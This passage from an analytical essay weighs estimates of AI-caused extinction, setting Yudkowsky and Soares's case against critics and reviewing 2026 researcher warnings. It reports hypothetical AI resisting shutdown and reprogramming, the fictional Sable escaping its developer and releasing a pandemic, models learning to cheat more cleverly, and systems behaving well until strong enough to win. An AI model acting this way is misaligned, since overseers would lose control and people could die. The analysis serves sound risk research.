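In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord repeated his estimate of one in ten and said that none of his numbers had moved very far. He thought the news about AI was mixed. Leading developers had turned from game-playing agents to language models, which are not inherently agents and are trained on a great deal of writing about human values, though he noted that people would probably be able to build powerful agents from them. Governments had begun to take the risk seriously, but the largest technology companies were racing one another, which he expected to encourage riskier releases. Ord rounds most of his figures to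 the nearest factor of ten, so only large changes in his views would alter them. Carlsmith's move from 5 percent to just over 10 percent would not have changed a figure rounded this way.

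## The argument that catastrophe is likely

Nate Soares, who gave the highest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, sets out his reasons in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kraus (2025), in a critical review titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the book's thesis: if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The thesis is about future AI. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for superintelligence, but they are confident that someone will eventually build it. Companies are already trying, could use AI to speed up the research, and expect to profit from it.

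Yudkowsky and Soares combine two general claims about intelligent agents with three claims about how companies train AI and how a conflict with AI would go. All five claims face serious objections, many of which they answer in the book or its online supplement.

### Intelligence does not guarantee good goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which is useful for any goal. A machine could therefore be superb at planning and have no final goal except calculating the digits of pi. The thesis contradicts the common assumption that a mind clever enough to take over the world would be wise enough not to want to.

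Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood morality would want to act on it. If so, a superintelligence might become good by reasoning about morality. Bostrom replies that a machine could be brilliant at planning and still lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts. His reply seems sound, because the ability to plan would be enough to make the machine dangerous.

However, Bostrom limits the thesis in a footnote to what is logically possible, which makes it much weaker than people sometimes suppose. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* likewise describes it as a claim that possible designs include both AIs that only want to make paperclips and AIs that are nice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that writers on AI risk defend the modest claim that intelligence and bad goals can go together, then argue as if intelligence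 and goals had almost no connection in practice. The thesis removes one reason to be confident that superintelligence will be safe, but it doesn't show how likely superintelligence is to be dangerous.

### Most goals give a reason to seek power

Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It will calculate more of them if it is still running next year, if it has more computers, and if nobody gives it a different goal. It therefore has reasons to avoid being switched off, to acquire resources and to resist reprogramming, even if it places no value on its own survival. This is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. Bostrom compares such sub-goals to filing a tax return, which people with different ambitions all do, though hardly anyone has an urge to.

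MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, draws a stronger conclusion in *The problem* (2025), its introduction to the subject. It argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, because humans couldn't survive in most of the worlds it might try to bring about. It also argues that not knowing the AI's goals doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as not knowing whether a lottery ticket will win doesn't make the odds even.

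The lottery comparison leaves out how an AI gets its goals. Developers train AI on human writing and reward it for being helpful, rather than picking a goal at random from all possible goals. The proportion of possible goals that would be disastrous therefore matters little unless training is very bad at shaping the AI's goals.

Another objection is that only a system with goals about the future has much reason to stay switched on. A program that answers a question and stops would gain nothing by running longer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks also trains it to "want" success, in the same sense that the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win when it protects its queen and sets traps because doing so wins games. Companies are deliberately building AI agents of this kind because they are useful. That is a good reason to expect goal-directed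 AI, but an agent might still find it easier to cooperate with people than to fight them, depending on its goal and its chance of winning.

### Training rewards behaviour

Engineers build a modern AI system by setting up billions of adjustable numbers and using a simple procedure to change them, little by little, until the system's answers score well. They do not write goals into it. Nobody can read the finished numbers and work out how the system will behave, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares call AI "grown, not crafted". The score depends only on what the system does during training, so a system that wants to help people could score the same as one that wants something else but has learned that helpfulness earns a high score.

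Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that survive and reproduce, but it produced people who crave ice cream and Doritos. Craving sugar and fat helped people survive when both were scarce, but became unhealthy once supermarkets made them plentiful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI trained to be helpful and honest to acquire similarly odd preferences, which would become dangerous when it had enough power to act on them.

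Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer, whereas AI developers can stop training, check how it is going, devise clever tests and change their methods. He adds that they have to sell a product that works and obeys the law. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers may find a problem without being able to fix it. There is some evidence for this from Christiano and Wiblin (2026), who report in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Because the penalty acts on behaviour, it can teach a model either to stop cheating or to avoid getting caught. But this happens only sometimes, and the evolution analogy can't show how often developers will fail.

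Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism may be that AI could help solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI capable of finding the solution would already be too dangerous to trust, but Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is clever enough to produce useful ideas and still safe to use. Yudkowsky and Soares also think people "simply can't tell" correct proposals from incorrect ones. This is a very strong claim. People can often check an answer they could not have found, as when a mathematician checks someone else's proof. Alignment proposals are harder to check, since nobody can safely test one on a superintelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that checking is hopeless, not merely difficult.

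### A superintelligence could win a conflict

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. The switches in a computer chip work much faster than neurons, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also copy itself within minutes and invent weapons based on science that nobody yet understands. Three chapters of their book follow Sable, a fictional AI that secretly copies itself off its developer's computers, gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants.

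Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could stop Sable at many points in the story. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheaper AI programs could monitor everything a more advanced system writes. Even a superintelligence might need a long time to run the experiments required to invent self-replicating microscopic factories. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, some of them on humanity's side.

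Yudkowsky and Soares say a superintelligence would need few experiments, because it would run simulations, extract more from existing data and use its earliest results to build faster laboratories. They expect other AI agents to be no help against it, since people would not know how to align those either, and the agents might cooperate with one another against humanity. This second claim assumes that alignment has failed for every powerful system. If developers can align some of them, those systems could help defend people against the rest.

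The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports another objection from optimists, that any AI would need people to build and operate things in the physical world. Geoffrey Hinton thinks an AI could get around this limit, and says in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* that it could "cause complete chaos just by talking to people".

The argument that AI would defeat humanity is persuasive for a superintelligence, but less so for a system only slightly better than human experts. This helps explain why the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises thought total disempowerment so unlikely, since they were asked about systems that might excel at only a few powerful tasks.

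### The first failure could be the last

Engineers usually make technology safe by learning from accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could do this with superintelligence, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. They compare the problem to building space probes, whose defects often appear only after launch, and nuclear reactors, in which a reaction can escalate faster than operators can respond. They also compare it to computer security, where an attacker looks for the one case the defenders forgot, except that here the attacker could be the superintelligence itself.

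Developers can test weaker AI first, and use each generation to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that an AI too weak to kill everyone "is operating under a different regime" from one that could, so tests on the first can't guarantee that the second is safe, just as tests on Earth can't guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus points out that they don't explain why they expect such a sharp difference. They may be thinking of a sudden jump in ability, like the one between chimpanzees and humans. If AI improves gradually, the last safe system will closely resemble the first dangerous one, so tests on it will be much more informative.

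Gradual progress would not remove the danger entirely, because a system could pass every test by behaving well until it was strong enough to win. But it would give people more time to notice smaller failures and react. Kraus complains that hardly anyone reacts in the Sable story, where the developer does no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI regulations, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that warnings would make much difference because "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim Kraus thinks would need a book of its own.

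### From possible to nearly certain

A modest version of each claim is enough to show that catastrophe could happen, but someone would need a much stronger version of each to be nearly certain that it will.

| Claim | Enough for "possible" | Needed for "nearly certain" |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence does not guarantee good goals | A very capable AI could have harmful goals | Greater intelligence does almost nothing to improve an AI's goals |
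| Most goals give a reason to seek power | Some likely goals do | Nearly all likely goals do, and cooperation with people would serve them worse |
| Training rewards behaviour | Training can produce the wrong goals | Training nearly always does, and nobody finds a better method in time |
| A superintelligence could win | It might win | It would nearly always win, despite human defences and other AI |
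| The first failure could be the last | People might get no second chance | Earlier warnings almost never lead people to stop or fix the problem |

The modest versions of the argument are hard to reject. They justify taking the risk seriously, but are compatible with a probability of catastrophe of either 1 percent or 50 percent. The stronger versions rely mainly on analogies.

According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI. The estimate is even bolder than the book's thesis, which applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence. For Roose to die this way, someone has to build it in his lifetime, it has to have harmful goals, it has to defeat humanity, and nobody can correct the problem in time. If each condition is equally likely once the previous ones have been met, its probability *p* has to satisfy

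*p*⁴ = 0.995, so *p* ≈ 0.9987.

Yudkowsky would have to be almost 99.9 percent sure of each condition. If he were 90 percent sure of each, the result would be about 66 percent.

He would probably object to dividing up the problem this way, since he thinks that lists of stages make people underestimate probabilities. One can also be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. An amateur playing the chess engine Stockfish can be confident of losing without predicting a single move. This is a good argument about who would win a conflict, but it doesn't show that the AI would be humanity's opponent. To show that, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the claim that alignment is extremely difficult, which is the weakest part of the case for near certainty.

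The argument's other weak part is its prediction about how people will respond. *The Problem* calls human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with current methods, but adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that monitors most of the world's advanced AI chips and shuts down research that could lead to superintelligence. Someone who accepted all their technical claims but gave such a treaty a 50 percent chance of success would put the risk of extinction at no more than 50 percent.

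### Experts who see a high but uncertain risk

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "extinction doctrine" for the view that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence because researchers are not on track to learn how to control it in time. Several prominent researchers share the worry about alignment but are much less sure of the outcome.

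Some of them signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which said reducing that risk should be "a global priority". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award for computer science, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such concerns and show how many shared them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement achieved this, but it can't be used to estimate the risk, because someone who thought extinction had a 1 percent chance could sign it as readily as Yudkowsky could.

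Several researchers went further in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. International Business Times quotes his claim that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", though he gave no probability. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and suggested that a temporary ban on more capable models might be necessary.

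Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed with Coxon in a public reply: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Financial Express notes that the estimate was Hubinger's own, not an Anthropic forecast, and that he considered the risk from present models low. He feared "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors.

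Journalists soon mixed up the two statements. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline and attributed both to Coxon, though the article quoted Hubinger correctly. The Los Angeles Times wrote "this decade" in its summary and "within the next decade" in the article.

A day later, the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he saw a "greater than 10% chance" that AI could kill all humans within a decade. He called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate". According to NDTV, he added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", but that it would be "very foolish" to assume a chance as low as 1 percent.

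Derbyshire's question supplied both the probability and the period, so Hinton's answer is weaker evidence that he changed his mind than its implied yearly rate suggests. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, he told the Guardian in October that the chance of extinction was 10 to 20 percent over the next few decades, which is close to what he used to say. But he does seem to expect the danger sooner. In the BBC interview he said he had once thought it was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

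Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in the same week. *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026) quotes his warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If people build superintelligence without better alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die" (Mint, *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people*).

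Christiano was more specific in a series of lectures that November. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and defined a takeover as AI systems being in charge and people no longer being able to stop them. He thought a takeover was reasonably likely to kill many people, but would not necessarily kill everyone. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real probability was much lower, because he did not expect them to be so reckless. The 50 percent estimate is therefore conditional and is not his p(doom).

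Christiano's views on timing have changed a great deal. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave very powerful AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's newer view that there is a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

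Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Christiano expects people to lose control of a superintelligence built with today's methods. He is less pessimistic than they are largely because he thinks people may improve those methods, or slow AI development until they have.

### What a personal estimate adds

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when a head of alignment science says "10 percent", the public takes it as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Christiano largely agrees about the numbers. He told his audience that he had no quantitative model or comparable cases to draw on, and that any figure is a subjective opinion.

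An insider's warning can still be informative, because company researchers see results that the public does not. Hubinger said that recursive self-improvement was "happening faster than we thought". Financial Express reports that internal results had also made OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, more confident that progress could lead to it. Their statements are better evidence about the pace of research, which they can observe, than about the probability of extinction.

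How much a warning should change a reader's mind depends on how likely it would have been anyway. Suppose that a reader sees a 20 percent chance that companies have alarming private evidence. She thinks a given researcher would issue a warning with 60 percent probability if they had it, and with 30 percent probability if they did not. After hearing the warning, she should put the chance of alarming evidence at

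(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.33, or 33 percent.

If she decides that companies encourage such warnings as publicity, she might raise the 30 percent to 50 percent. The result then falls to 23 percent, so the warning is very weak evidence.

Several warnings in one week are also weaker evidence than they seem. Hubinger was replying to Coxon, and Derbyshire asked Hinton about a figure that was already in the news, so neither number was an independent estimate. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote that at Anthropic "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This may be because senior staff know more, but a company founded by people worried about AI may also promote those who share the worry.

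Some people suspect that the warnings are marketing, since a product that might destroy the world sounds very powerful. The Los Angeles Times mentions another possible motive, that large companies want regulations to keep out new competitors. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a third suspicion, that companies want an excuse to slow their enormous spending.

Coxon anticipated the objection that such warnings are marketing. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that executives choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. His denial proves little, since someone taking part in a stunt would say the same. His resignation is better evidence, because he gave up his job and publicly accused his employer of irresponsibility shortly before its expected stock market listing. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning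 superintelligence would also be poor advertising. Marketing can't explain why Yudkowsky, who wants to shut the industry down, was giving similar warnings long before these companies existed.

The marketing theory therefore doesn't fit these people well. But sincere people can be wrong, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's number on different grounds, saying it was based on neither science nor research. Hinton replied, according to DoNews, that he was not making a prediction and only wanted to convey that the danger was serious. He said nobody would get into a car if they heard it had a 10 percent chance of rolling over. Few people would get in at 1 percent either, so the comparison supports caution but not the 10 percent figure.

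## The argument that the risk is small

People who think the risk is small tend to hold one of two beliefs. Some think human-level AI is far off, or needs inventions that nobody has made yet. Others think it may come soon but expect people to keep control of it. Amadori and colleagues call many of these views the "replacement doctrine", the idea that AI will take over much of people's work without ending civilisation or fundamentally reshaping it.

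Forecasters can arrive at the same low estimate of the risk either because they doubt that human-level AI will arrive soon or because they doubt that it would cause a catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives human-level AI a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2050, and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it does. Another gives it an 80 percent chance of arriving and a 1.25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Both put the risk at 1 percent. If a laboratory convinced them tomorrow that it had built human-level AI, the first forecaster's estimate would jump to about 20 percent, while the second's would rise only to about 1.25 percent.

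### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that many steps separate the laboratory from deployment. A company has to turn a model into a product, users have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to prevent harm.

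They have good evidence that some of these steps are slow. In an earlier study, they collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety is one reason adoption is slow. A hospital program for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Although 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, its use took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

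*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario has AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. It says Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace. The two sides also disagree about how much AI is used now. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two studies are very unlikely to have measured the same behaviour.

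The forecasters argue more convincingly that the risk of catastrophe depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new model, but an AI company can use it for AI research as soon as it exists.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since separated their economic argument from their argument about safety. Their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but not about danger. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asks whether AI is "normal" at all. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and base their case on society's ability to withstand attacks and recover. Their essay is about people who misuse AI, but the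 concession seems to apply equally to a rogue system, which could copy itself to other computers without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect slow economic change, but a much weaker reason to expect safety.

Their case that the risk from rogue AI is small depends more on control. They think people can control advanced AI without first solving alignment, by auditing systems before release, monitoring them in use and limiting what they can access. They say this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also argue that many limits on an AI's power are external, so the AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

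AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability, because it buys time. But its forecasters compare using these methods against a hostile superintelligence to using ordinary computer security against Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency. So the dispute is largely about how capable AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests, since much of the error in such tasks is unavoidable. AI Futures Project accepts that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. Forecasting has improved within a generation, first when researchers identified superforecasters and then when teams of them used better tools.

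Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability of catastrophe and argue that such numbers should not guide policy. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. That is a reason to do the research, but it doesn't make the risk small in the meantime, because the research could also show that the danger is real.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main thesis in 2026. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, includes "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", an August 2026 essay that draws on two case studies. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan has said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is a useful test, although people could argue at length about whether a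 given product had passed it.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that a technology's effects can arrive gradually at first even if it is unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

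### Limits to runaway improvement

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, each generation of AI would face a harder problem than the last, and progress could slow even as the AI systems doing the research got smarter.

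One reply is that the number of transistors on a chip, doubling every two years, grew about three-million-fold over the same 43 years, while the research effort required grew only 18-fold. If chips could have done the research themselves, the supply of researchers would have grown much faster than the need for them. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that progress can accelerate even as each improvement takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel and share their results.

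Thorstad replies that more computing power is not the same as more intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly steady gains in performance. A millionfold increase in computing power might therefore yield a much smaller increase in research ability. Settling the argument requires estimating both how fast research gets harder and how much AI improves it.

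Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) attempt such an estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in the number of human researchers or the computing power used for training. This requires less than an intelligence explosion, which they define as AI capabilities becoming infinite in finite time.

Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests of AI. By one estimate, AI algorithms become three times as efficient every year, meaning that developers need a third of the computing power to reach a given ability. A threefold gain is worth about 7.1 points on the index. But research effort has also roughly tripled each year, as companies hired more people and bought more chips for experiments. For AI to sustain the pace without that growth, those 7.1 points would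 have to triple research effort on their own. If each point raises research effort by a fraction *x*, then

(1 + *x*)^7.1 = 3, so *x* ≈ 0.17, or 17 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues use a slightly different approximation and put the threshold at 15 percent.

They then compare this threshold with experience at Anthropic. Its Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain would be only 9 percent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

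However, the conclusion depends on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is worth about 15 points. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold falls to about 7.6 percent per point, and a gain of 9 percent per point would exceed it. If Claude has only doubled productivity, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain is 4.4 percent per point, below both thresholds. The evidence therefore favours Thorstad for now, but not by a wide margin. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. In one comparison they cite, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

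Feedback below the threshold still speeds things up. On the main estimate, it has about 56 percent of the strength it needs. Each improvement then leads to another about 0.56 times as large, and so on, for a total of

1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3.

An extra push from new researchers or chips would thus eventually produce about 2.3 times as much progress as it would without feedback.

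Another of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that bottlenecks could stop an acceleration after it starts. Suppose that training a model involves two computations that need equal computing power. If AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one but can't improve the other, the total only halves. AI researchers would also need computers for experiments, which used far more of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 than its final training runs did. Progress may also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will get much better at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at the messier work that most of the economy depends on.

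Narrow progress would be less reassuring if it included progress in hacking, which it could, because software attacks are often easy to check too. A catastrophe also doesn't require runaway improvement, which is not part of any of Carlsmith's six premises. Slower progress would give people more time to notice and fix problems, so Thorstad's argument should lower most people's estimates, but it doesn't explain why his own is so low. He was the philosopher among Carlsmith's reviewers, and his estimate of 0.00002 percent came mainly from his answers on alignment and disempowerment.

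### Designs that people can control

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, believes that language models will not reach human-level intelligence and that the systems that eventually do can be safe by design. Lists of p(doom) estimates usually put his below 0.01 percent, and Axios' 2026 account of his views does not suggest that he has changed his mind.

One of his arguments against language models is that their errors accumulate. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces is right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1 percent and 500 pieces, that is less than 1 percent. But if the model notices and corrects 95 percent of its mistakes, the effective error rate is 0.05 percent and the chance of a right answer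 is about 78 percent. Newer models often check their work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, though they still fail most of the complex debugging problems in such tests.

LeCun also argues that text leaves out much of what children learn by seeing. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly 2 megabytes a second, which comes to about 10^14 bytes. This is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, but it teaches the child how objects move and what happens when somebody pushes them. LeCun thinks AI needs to learn a similar "world model" from video and other sensory data. He may be right that language models are a poor route to robots. It is much less clear whether they need such a model to do AI research or break into computers,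 and those abilities matter more for rogue AI.

His low estimate rests mainly on the claim that people will design human-level AI well, not on a very distant date for its arrival. In late 2024 he wrote that it would take several years if not a decade, while warning that it could take much longer. In the system he proposes, the AI uses its world model to predict the results of possible actions and picks the ones that best meet objectives its designers have set. Some of these objectives are guardrails, such as never hurting anyone, which the AI can't change. He expects engineers to improve the guardrails through trial and error, as they did with jet engines. He also argues that the wish to dominate evolved in social animals and doesn't come with intelligence.

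Critics such as Stuart Russell reply that a machine does not need a wish to dominate in order to resist shutdown, because almost any goal would give it a reason to do so (instrumental convergence). LeCun answers that only incompetent engineers would give a powerful machine an objective without safeguards. But the machine he proposes would search for the plan that best satisfies its written objectives, and a capable planner may find one that obeys the wording of a guardrail but defeats its purpose. Engineers could fix such gaps by trial and error only if the early failures were small enough to survive.

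Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, are optimistic about the methods LeCun wants to replace. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. They intend their argument to cover superhuman AI, so their low estimate doesn't depend on such AI being far off.

Belrose and Pope argue that developers have much more power over an AI than parents or governments have over a person. Developers can inspect and change every number in the system, test it in thousands of invented situations, and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. Even the human brain's reward system, which works by fairly simple rules, reliably gives most people empathy and love for their children. Belrose and Pope expect engineers with better tools to do at least as well at giving AI good values. They also think AI learns human values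 early and easily, because nearly everything people write reflects those values.

In a later essay they attack the idea that harmful goals are likely because there are so many of them. The same reasoning would suggest that neural networks can't learn anything useful, because for any set of training examples, far more possible programs fit those examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both. Yet trained networks usually do well on new examples. This supports the objection that training, unlike the lottery in MIRI's comparison, doesn't pick goals at random. It doesn't show which goals training favours, and success on ordinary new examples doesn't prove that an AI would behave well if it had a chance to seize power.

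Belrose and Pope's point about access is also weaker than it looks, because developers can change any number inside a model but mostly can't tell what the numbers mean. The point would be stronger if developers could read a model's goals directly.

The two optimistic arguments also don't simply add up to a lower risk than either suggests alone, because they concern different kinds of AI. Belrose and Pope's evidence comes from systems trained largely to imitate human writing. If LeCun is right that human-level AI needs a different design, much of that evidence may not apply to it. If he is wrong, companies will reach human-level AI with language models first, so the guardrails in his design will offer no protection.

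### Gaps in the standard argument

In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, set out the usual argument as three claims and looked for weaknesses in each. The claims are that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be very bad by human standards, and that the future will very likely be bad if most such systems have bad goals.

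She thinks the first claim depends on a vague idea of pursuing a goal. Businesses want AI that gets things done, but an AI could do that as a human employee does, with habits, limits and a sense of when to stop. Such a system might be useful without trying to reshape the world. The best reply is that competition may reward systems that pursue their tasks more and more single-mindedly. That would make the first claim more plausible over time, though how far developers will go is uncertain.

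Against the second claim, Grace argues that an AI's values might be slightly wrong without being disastrous. AI programs learned to draw realistic human faces from examples, even though nobody could write down exactly what makes a face look right. Perhaps they can learn human values equally well. Critics answer that drawing a typical face is an easier test than finding the most face-like picture possible. When researchers search for the image that a recognition program scores highest, they often get something no person would recognise. The comparison is therefore less reassuring if AI pushes a learned goal to an extreme than if it behaves as people typically do.

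As for the third claim, she points out that humans dominate other animals largely because they cooperate and build on one another's knowledge, and that an individual human brain achieves little alone. People with good AI tools might keep up with independent AI agents. Some tasks also leave little room to improve on human performance, such as noughts and crosses, where a genius can only draw against a competent child. However, AI systems can read most of what humanity has written and can cooperate with copies of themselves, so they may not be as limited as a lone human brain.

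Grace presents these as gaps in the argument, and they don't establish that AI is safe. Two months later she published an essay urging people to consider slowing AI down. A reader could find all of her objections fairly persuasive and still be worried. If the reader gave each of the three claims a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, the probability that all three hold would be 12.5 percent, slightly above the median in her project's newest survey of AI researchers. To get below 1 percent with equally likely claims, the reader would have to give each one less than about a 22 percent chance.

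Her most general objection is that the argument would also apply to corporations. A large company can do things no individual can, and it pursues profit, which differs from what people value overall. The same three steps imply that companies should already have destroyed the world, yet people mostly keep them in check with laws, competition and public pressure. The comparison shows that powerful organisations with imperfect goals don't necessarily cause catastrophe. But companies have so far depended on human workers, who can refuse an order, resign or tell the police. A company staffed entirely by AI systems would lose that safeguard.

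## What AI progress and incidents show

Optimists and pessimists about AI have both made predictions that people can now check, some about how quickly AI would improve and others about how AI systems would behave once they could work for hours without supervision. Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction by 2100, but forecasters who were badly wrong about 2025 might deserve less trust about the rest of the century.

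### Forecasts that have come due

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament, 38 had known answers when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of these were about how well AI would do on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems later achieved.

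| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

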